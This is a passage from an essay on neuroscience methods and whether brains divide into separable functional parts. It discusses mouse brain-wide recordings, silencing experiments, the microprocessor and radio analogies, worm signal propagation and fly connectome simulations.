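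Neurons in early visual areas responded briefly to each fast moment. In frontal cortex and several other regions, the response lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, so a second fast moment could add to the effect of the first. Many regions therefore added up evidence, while early visual areas mostly tracked the present moment. Khilkevich and colleagues found that this pattern appeared only after the mice had learned the task.

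Movement signals also differ between regions. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked to the left or right. They used video of each mouse's face and paws to predict its neural activity. With one method, the video accounted for about 18% of the variation in neural activity in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, and about 10% in the midbrain. More powerful methods raised the figures but left the regions in the same order.

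The researchers then shifted the video in time. If a region issues commands, its activity should match what the animal does slightly later. If it receives sensations caused by movement, its activity should match what the animal did slightly earlier. Neurons in the medulla tended to match later movements, which makes sense because the medulla helps control the face and mouth. Most other regions contained a mixture of neurons that matched later movements and neurons that matched earlier ones.

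Within the thalamus, the strength of the movement signal differed between named subdivisions, but it also changed gradually from place to place. The row of five cells is similar, because its two ends differ without a sharp boundary between them. Labeling each region would capture part of the pattern but exaggerate the borders.

### From a signal to a job

A researcher may be able to decode a choice from a brain region that has no influence on it, just as someone can read the time from a clock's reflection in a window. The region might receive a copy of the command to move, for instance, or respond to a change in alertness that accompanies the decision.

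To rule out some explanations for the choice signals, Meshulam and colleagues used only activity from before the wheel moved, which excludes sensations caused by turning it, and controlled for the side of the patch. They acknowledge that the signals might still include copies of motor commands. Yet they conclude that their data "rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems" supports the behaviour. This goes too far, because the recordings show where information is present, not where the brain uses it. The neuroscientist Long Ding, who was not involved, asked in The Transmitter: "where is it actually used for the next decision, for learning?"

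A missing signal is also unreliable evidence that a region lacks a function. The region might use a code that a simple decoder can't read, or its relevant cells might lie between the probes. Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% of neurons responded to the side of the patch, possibly because most of the recorded cells respond to other parts of the visual field.

Damaging a region to learn its function can also mislead. Otchy and colleagues showed in rats and songbirds that an animal may fail at a task because losing one region disrupts another, and may later manage without the lost region. Recording and damage mislead in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

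### What silencing adds

Researchers can switch off a small patch of cortex for a second or so by using light to activate neurons that inhibit their neighbours. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, used this method and also recorded brain activity in mice that compared two visual patterns and answered by turning a wheel. Activity related to movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex. But silencing a patch biased the mice's choices only if the patch was in the visual areas or in a frontal area called MOs.

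Other experiments have found similarly selective effects. *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* describes mice that felt a stimulus on the whiskers on each side and licked towards the stronger one. The researchers silenced 17 pairs of sites, one pair at a time. Silencing during the stimulus had an effect at only two pairs, one in the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers and one in a frontal area that helps control licking.

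In *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, silencing the auditory cortex made mice respond less to sounds, and silencing the whisker areas made them respond less to touch. Silencing frontal areas reduced both kinds of response. Silencing the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, made the mice respond more to touch. So the areas contributed to the same task in different ways. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* likewise reports that silencing visual, lateral sensory and frontal sites had different effects while mice combined sights and sounds.

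These results are the strongest reason not to conclude from the brain-wide maps that every region does everything, but they come only from the parts of the cortex that light can reach through the skull. The experiments did not test the midbrain and hindbrain, where the map by Meshulam and colleagues found some of its strongest choice signals.

A failure to find an effect can also be misleading. In monkeys, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually become more active as the animal gathers evidence, for example about which way a cloud of dots is moving. Many researchers thought the decision formed there. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* recounts that silencing LIP changed which target monkeys looked at in free choices but did not affect their judgements of motion. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique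 causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reached a similar conclusion about judgements of number, although researchers had reported neurons that respond to number in the same region.

This seemed to show that LIP merely reflects decisions made elsewhere. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing LIP on one side did bias the judgements of four monkeys. The bias faded while the neurons were still silent, partly within a single session and partly over several. Averaging over the sessions might therefore have hidden it. LIP normally contributes to these decisions, but the brain can soon compensate when it is silenced.

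The best experiments silence one area while recording from another. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* describes recordings from LIP while researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Activity in LIP neurons built up for longer than it did without the silencing, and just before the monkey committed to a choice they were firing about 26 times a second instead of 21. The researchers concluded that the mechanism that ends the decision lies downstream of LIP. This is a successful decomposition of the kind Bechtel and Richardson describe, because it divides a decision into gathering evidence and stopping, and gives different regions different roles in each.

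The same method can separate signals within one region. A part of the hippocampus called CA1 carries information about both where an animal is and where it is going. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, silencing a small region of the thalamus weakened information about goals in CA1 but left information about places intact. So although CA1 carries both signals, it does not produce both by itself.

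Whether an area is necessary can also depend on how the animal solves the problem. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* reports that animals needed CA1 to find a location by its position in the surroundings, but not by its position relative to their own bodies. MOs, which biased visual choices in the experiment by Zatka-Haas and colleagues, seems to have another role. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports that silencing MOs made mice slower to respond and less inclined to keep repeating a choice.

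MOs might perform one operation that both tasks need, or a different one in each. Silencing can't distinguish these possibilities because it shows only that the area matters. Researchers could instead record the signals entering and leaving MOs during one task, work out how the output depends on the input, and use that relationship to predict the output during the other task. If the prediction succeeded, MOs would have a function of its own in the sense that systems-level reductionism needs. If it failed even with all the important inputs measured, Pessoa would be right about MOs.

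## Whether the usual methods would find the right parts

Failing to find simple parts in a brain is informative only if the methods would have found any that existed. Researchers can check this by trying the same methods on a machine whose parts they already know.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined a group of biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. The radio has about a hundred components, and the biologists know only that it is a box that should play music.

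### The Most Important Component

The biologists buy many identical working radios and sort the components by colour and shape. Then they remove components one at a time. Someone finds that removing a certain wire stops the music, and then finds a long metal object attached to that wire, which is named the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory discovers that some radios play without this object but need a graphite one, which is named the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody notices a switch that determines which object a radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise the objects as two aerials for different wavebands. The biologists' results are all correct, but they don't explain how a radio works.

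Lazebnik thinks the biologists could repair a radio with a visibly burnt component. They would have little chance of fixing one with several adjustable components out of tune, because the fault would not show in how the parts looked or were connected. Lobster stomach circuits raise the same problem, since someone could know every neuron and synapse in one and still not know how they were tuned.

Lazebnik argues that an engineer would do better because engineers use a more precise notation. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the important quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so engineers can spot an amplifier in a device they have never seen and calculate what it does. A typical biologist's diagram puts the protein the biologist studies in the middle and connects it to everything else with arrows, which predicts very little.

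Better notation would help biologists, but engineers also benefit from having built radios out of amplifiers and other standard units. A formal language would reveal similar units in a cell only if the cell had them. The feed-forward loops in bacteria and yeast suggest that cells have some.

### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the usual methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, which made it possible to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

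Engineers already know what a correct description of the processor should include. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into control signals. An arithmetic unit then works on numbers held in small stores called registers. One register, the accumulator, holds the results of arithmetic, and a few status bits record properties of each result, such as whether it was zero.

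The researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might mistakenly conclude that some of those 385 are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

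But no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. They belong to circuits that do simple things such as adding. Suppose that losing one transistor leaves the "carry" stuck at 0 when the chip adds two binary digits:

| Sum | Correct answer | Answer without the transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 0 + 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 1 + 1 | 10 | 00 |

If a researcher removes a transistor that handles carrying in addition, a game that never adds 1 and 1 while starting up will run normally, but a game that does may crash. If the researcher tests only these games, the transistor will appear to belong to the second, though it does the same job in every program that needs a carry. Jonas and Kording point out that removal would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. Neuroscientists would similarly need tasks that use only one kind of computation,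 and these are very hard to design.

Removing an important part may have no visible effect even without compensation. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, describes a circuit in which cell X inhibits cells Y and Z, and Z also inhibits Y. Removing X lifts its inhibition of both cells, but Z then inhibits Y more strongly. If these effects cancel out, a researcher who records only from Y will conclude that X has no influence on it.

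The other methods gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results:

| Method | What it revealed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store information, invert signals or control registers | How the groups together carry out an instruction |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples shown was directly involved in setting brightness |
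| Using one region's past activity to predict another's future activity | Registers affect the accumulator, and decoders affect the status bits | In *Pitfall*, no sign that the accumulator affects the registers, which it does |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | What the chip was computing |

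Jonas and Kording judge the first of these methods a little too harshly. They object that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, but an inverter and a storage element have different jobs, and a student who learned this from the wiring would have made some progress. The tuning curves are more worrying, because neuroscientists often take such a curve as a clue to what a neuron is for. Here the correlations probably arose because brightness and transistor activity both changed from one stage of a game to the next.

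### What a chip can show about a brain

Jonas and Kording chose the 6502 microprocessor because people already know how it works and can check whether a method finds the right answer. They accept that brains are different. Neurons are noisy and typically have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and far more of them work at once. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 over a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and researchers can observe and alter every part of it.

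One difference makes the comparison unfair. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the program in memory distinguishes *Donkey Kong* from *Pitfall*, so looking for a game among the transistors was bound to fail. A brain has no obvious equivalent of a separate, swappable program, so a search for an area that recognises faces has a better chance, and electrical stimulation suggests that search succeeded. The study is a good reason to distrust particular inferences, such as the one from "necessary for this task" to "specialised for this task", but it doesn't show that the methods are equally bad on brains.

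The chip has modules with known boundaries and known functions, and the methods still didn't recover the way they work together. So when similar methods fail to find modules in a brain, the failure is weak evidence that there are none. Suppose that a method misses modules 90% of the time when they exist, and correctly reports none when they don't. Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should respond to a failure by raising the probability that there are no modules to:

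1 / (1 + 0.9) = 53%

The same caution applies to apparent successes, since the removal experiment produced 385 transistors that looked at least partly specialised for particular games.

### A worm's wiring and its signals

Neuroscientists might avoid some of these problems by studying an animal small enough to map completely. Control theorists have already used the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to make correct predictions about its movement. In *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016) grouped neurons that share many connections and obtained a simple modular architecture, whose modules had likely roles such as amplifying signals or coordinating muscles. But they inferred these roles by simulating signals on the diagram, which works only if real signals travel along the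 connections it shows.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watched how the other neurons in the head responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

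Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other than neurons further apart in the diagram. Yet many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs that should hardly have interacted gave strong responses. Signals can also take indirect routes, so the researchers built a model to predict each neuron's response from the whole diagram. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Letting a computer choose the best strength and sign for each connection helped, but the fit remained poor.

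Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. Three types of neuron that responded strongly to RID in normal worms responded weakly or not at all in mutants that can't release these chemicals properly. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

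The disagreement may be smaller in healthy worms. The animals were immobilised during the recordings, and the genetic changes needed for the experiment had left them moving at a fifth of normal speed or less. The model also relied on an assumption about how quickly neurons respond. But errors in the model can't explain why RID affects cells it barely connects to.

The modules researchers find depend on the data they use. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares groups of neurons from a simulation based on wiring with six groups that other researchers had derived from measured signals. The two sets of groups were meaningfully different, although they didn't cover exactly the same neurons. Near-decomposability depends on how strongly the parts interact, and a wiring diagram mainly shows which parts are connected, so the measured signals are the better guide.

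### A fly brain with identical neurons

The fruit fly has the largest brain that biologists have mapped in full. A consortium published the wiring of a female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. It is remarkably crude. Every neuron obeys the same two equations:

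dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 millivolts to the g of the receiving neuron, or subtracts the same amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and then returns to rest. Since the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, the voltage rises by only about 16% of the amount added to g. A resting neuron therefore fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

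The researchers adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They took the rest from earlier work, and they used predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, chemical signals that drift through the brain, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons are silent until something activates them.

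Shiu and colleagues tested whether this was enough to explain how a fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and ten did. Of the 95 that it predicted would not, four did, so it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But only 14 types made the proboscis extend, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87% of the time. The model's identification of ten of those 14 with only one false positive is more impressive.

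Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the 106 types. The model predicted that one group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracts flies to weak salt, would discourage feeding unless the fly also tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae make 103 and 78 synapses on the same cell, and the model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it. Counting synapses could not have shown this.

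The fly model fails to reproduce the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which makes the proboscis extend, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it does nothing. The model also fails for Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which are among the chemicals that can drift between cells. Judging from the worm, a model that omits these chemicals could be badly wrong. The fly model may have done so well partly because feeding and grooming involve short, strong pathways from the senses to the muscles.

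### Fly maps in 2026

Newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published one for a male in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. They belong to 11,691 types, a very large number for such a small animal, with an average of 14 neurons per type.

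There is new evidence both for and against separable parts. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in June by another team, examined whether control of the fly's behaviour passes through one central pathway or is spread over loosely coupled modules. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports that local circuits in the relevant parts of the body control many behaviours. But HHMI Janelia, which led the work on the male map, notes that although only a small fraction of neurons differ between the sexes, differences in their connections spread through the nervous system. Both findings come from wiring, so someone still has to measure how strong the interactions are.

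The male map also led to a wave of videos of simulated flies playing computer games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined those with published code and found that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. Some add a flexible learning program to the wiring, and that program could play the game by itself. The brain simulation that the company Eon Systems connected to a virtual body in March cannot form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains.

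A more serious attempt appeared at a neuroscience conference in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use brain maps to predict the movement of virtual flies") (许, 2026) describes a model that connects the nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensors. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons that carry signals down from the brain became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. Some of the same researchers had earlier predicted the activity of individual neurons in the fly's visual system from its wiring and a guess that its purpose was to detect movement. Embden and Meyerhof made progress on fermentation in much the same way, by asking what the reactions were for.

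### An argument that it can't be done

The computer scientist Andreas Schierwagen (2012), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that better tools will not help. Reverse engineering means taking a system apart, working out what each part does, and rebuilding the system from the parts. He says this assumes that an ability like vision divides into smaller abilities, each performed by one physical part that works the same way outside the system. He objects that functions and parts need not match one to one, as shown by degeneracy, where different parts can perform the same function. He also objects that nobody can infer a system's internal organisation from its behaviour.

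Schierwagen bases the most ambitious step in his argument on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described modelling as a relation between a natural system and a formal one. In the fly simulation, for example, the researchers translate the taste of sugar into numbers, calculate what follows, and translate the result back into a movement of the proboscis. The model succeeds if the real fly makes the same movement. Rosen called a system simple if a computer could in principle run every model of it. A complex system has at least one model that no computer could run, because the system's parts are defined in terms of one another in a loop. Taking the system apart breaks the loop and destroys what made it complex. Schierwagen concludes that the brain is complex in this sense and that reverse engineering "must necessarily fail".

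He is right that functional and physical parts often don't match, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Each of the three games run on the 6502 chip uses many transistors, and many transistors serve all three. Engineers still understand the chip completely, and enthusiasts reverse-engineered it from photographs. The mismatch refutes only the version of decomposition in which each function has its own part.

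The point about behaviour is also true but limited, because biologists can open the animal and manipulate what they find. Strong nonlinear interactions do not by themselves make a system impossible to decompose, contrary to Schierwagen's view. A transistor is nonlinear, and so is every neuron in the fly model. White's criterion, whether a part obeys the same laws inside the system as outside it, is better here.

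The remaining argument depends on Rosen's loops. Ordinary feedback loops don't support it, because a computer can easily simulate them, as it can the loop that controls blood glucose. Schierwagen would have to show that brains contain the special kind of loop that no computer can simulate, but he only asserts that the brain is a complex, integrated system and therefore can't be decomposed. Even if he were right, some models of the brain might still be computable and accurate enough to be useful. The fly model is an early example, although it divides the brain into neurons rather than into the handful of functional parts that a systems-level reductionist wants.

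### Whether a simulation counts as understanding

A simulation of a fly might still not explain how the fly works, even if all its predictions came true. Jonas and Kording had a simulation that accurate for the 6502 chip before they began, and it did not explain how the chip works. *Connectomes*, a review of wiring diagrams, makes a related point about current simulations, calling each one "a twin of the wiring" that runs under assumed rules in a single state.

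Whether a perfect simulation would be enough depends on what one wants from it. Lazebnik's test is whether someone can repair the system, and a simulation might pass, since a doctor could try every possible repair on it first. The neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio asked for more, wanting to know what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. A simulation copied from a wiring diagram reproduces the physical parts without explaining the problem or the procedure.

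Systems-level reductionism also requires the explanation to be short. The fly model has only a few short rules, but it also needs a list of about 50 million synaptic connections. If nobody can shorten that list, knowing the rules isn't enough to explain the fly.

But a simulation makes it much easier to look for a shorter explanation. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the model to trigger grooming of the antennae, then silenced the most responsive neurons one at a time. Silencing only three other cells reduced the activity of a key output neuron by more than 20%, and these belonged to types that biologists had already identified in living flies. Feeding depended on more neurons. In the model, 47 neurons responded to sugar and could each activate the proboscis, and silencing 14 of them noticeably weakened the response. Researchers could repeat this for a large, randomly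 chosen set of behaviours and count how often a few neurons account for most of the effect.
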